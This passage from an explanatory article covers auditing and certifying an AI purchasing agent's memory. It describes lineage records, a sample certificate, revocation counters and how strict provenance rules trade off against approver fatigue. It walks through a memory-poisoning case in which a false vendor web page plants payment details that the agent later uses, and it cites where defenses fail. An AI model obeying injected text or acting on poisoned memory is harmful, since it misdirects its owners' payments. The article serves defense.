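Lineage also lets the auditor act that evening. By comparing the 30 entries with the payment log, the auditor can see that the payment in session 20 used m9. Nothing about m9 looks false, but the company can phone the vendor right away instead of waiting for a complaint about an unpaid invoice.

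Without lineage records, the auditor might still be able to certify part of the memory. If the session logs include the contents of each prompt, software can treat everything in a prompt as a parent of any entry the agent wrote from it. If the logs are gone, the auditor can certify only the entries saved before the agent first read outside text.

Even with lineage, a voting bound like SMSR's doesn't cover lies that employees or trusted suppliers put in.

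### A sample certificate

This invented certificate covers the memory for which the company has recorded lineage.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Store | Purchasing agent memory, 212 entries |
| Log root | 6e02…b5d9, at 18:00 UTC on December 4, 2026 |
| Starting state | Empty memory, before session 1 |
| Certified | Only authorized software wrote to the memory; 182 entries have no unendorsed outside ancestry |
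| Not certified | That any entry is true, or safe for every use |
| Policy | Version 3: everything in the prompt counts as a parent, and an unknown source counts as untrusted |
| Software | Hashes of the memory service, the lineage recorder and the payment gate |
| Detectors | Two scanners, with versions and thresholds; run on this root; no entries flagged |
| Endorsements | 12, each with the hash of the exact text, the endorser, the permitted use and the check made |
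| Exceptions | 30 entries, listed by identifier, which may not supply payment details |
| Source counters | The current revocation number of each outside source |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026, or any change to the policy or software |
| Grounds for revocation | A false source, a stolen key, a write that avoided the memory service, a missing parent or a withdrawn endorsement |
| Where to check | The company's revocation list, stored outside the memory |
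| Signer | The auditor |

The "not certified" line is needed because readers will otherwise assume the broadest meaning of "clean". The endorsement line records the check someone made, because "phoned the vendor on the number in our contract" is much more useful than "approved".

The agent will save more entries on December 5, but the certificate needn't lapse at once. A verifier can confirm that the new log contains the old one, then apply the policy to only the new records. If they all pass, the property still holds by the induction argument. The weekly expiry limits how long an undiscovered mistake can persist.

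Endorsements also need expiry dates. Ding and colleagues propose five rules for lasting agent state, one of which is that an expired permission can't justify a write or a tool call. Expiry has to cover derived entries too. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested source-checked memory with six language models. A rule that expired only word-for-word tool output gave the same results as no defense, because the models' own notes remained.

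### Revoking a certificate

When the company learns that the vendor's page was false, withdrawing the certificate is not enough, because an old backup may still contain m9 with labels that were valid at the time. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every source a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one when the source's owner revokes or corrects it. Each derived entry stores the counter values of all its sources, direct and indirect. If a stored value is lower than the current one, the software stops trusting the entry's old label.

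Entries m7 and m9 both store a counter of 0 for the web page. Revoking the page raises its current counter to 1, which invalidates both entries without anyone finding every copy. The current counters are kept outside the checkpoints, so restoring a backup can't roll them back. Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design, which, like the certificate, depends on complete lineage. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen and colleagues rank capability revocation among the weakest areas of research on agent security.

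If someone steals a signing key, the auditor should revoke every certificate issued after the theft and fall back on the last witnessed root before it.

### Strict rules and tired endorsers

The claim about outside ancestry is the most useful one an auditor can certify for a changing memory, and the burden it imposes depends on how strict the rule is. ClawMMU is at the strict end and treats the language model itself as an untrusted source, because injected text can steer whatever the model writes. Everything the agent works out for itself therefore stays at the lowest level of authority until the owner approves it. The agent can read such an entry but can't use it to justify an action.

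Louck measured part of this tradeoff. In the design Louck tested, an outside value can also gain authority without the user if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and the bank, confirm it. Two copies of one web page don't count. When Louck switched off the mechanism for raising authority, attacks still never succeeded, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. When Louck instead removed the labels that record each entry's origin, attacks succeeded as often as with no defense.

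A looser rule lets more entries through by asking someone to approve them, so it relies on the approver's judgment. *Ask, Forget, Repair* assumes a simulated user who approves a planted value 10% of the time. If each decision is independent, an attacker who gets seven such requests to this user has a 52% chance of getting at least one approved. Real users may do worse. Jha and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. A language model acting as the approver doesn't get tired, but it reads text that the attacker may have written, and many of the verifiers in the PerMIT tests rejected a good deal of harmless work.

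For the purchasing company, the best compromise is to be strict about what the agent does and lenient about what it reads. The agent can use unendorsed notes to answer a question about delivery times, but any account number from outside has to match the vendor records or be confirmed by phone. This gives up the protection of PerMIT's second theorem, so a dishonest web page could still bias the agent's comparison of two suppliers. But it makes the endorser's job manageable. Approving every memory the agent saves would mean thousands of decisions a year, most about things the employee can't check. Vendors change their bank accounts far less often, and the employee can call someone to verify each change.
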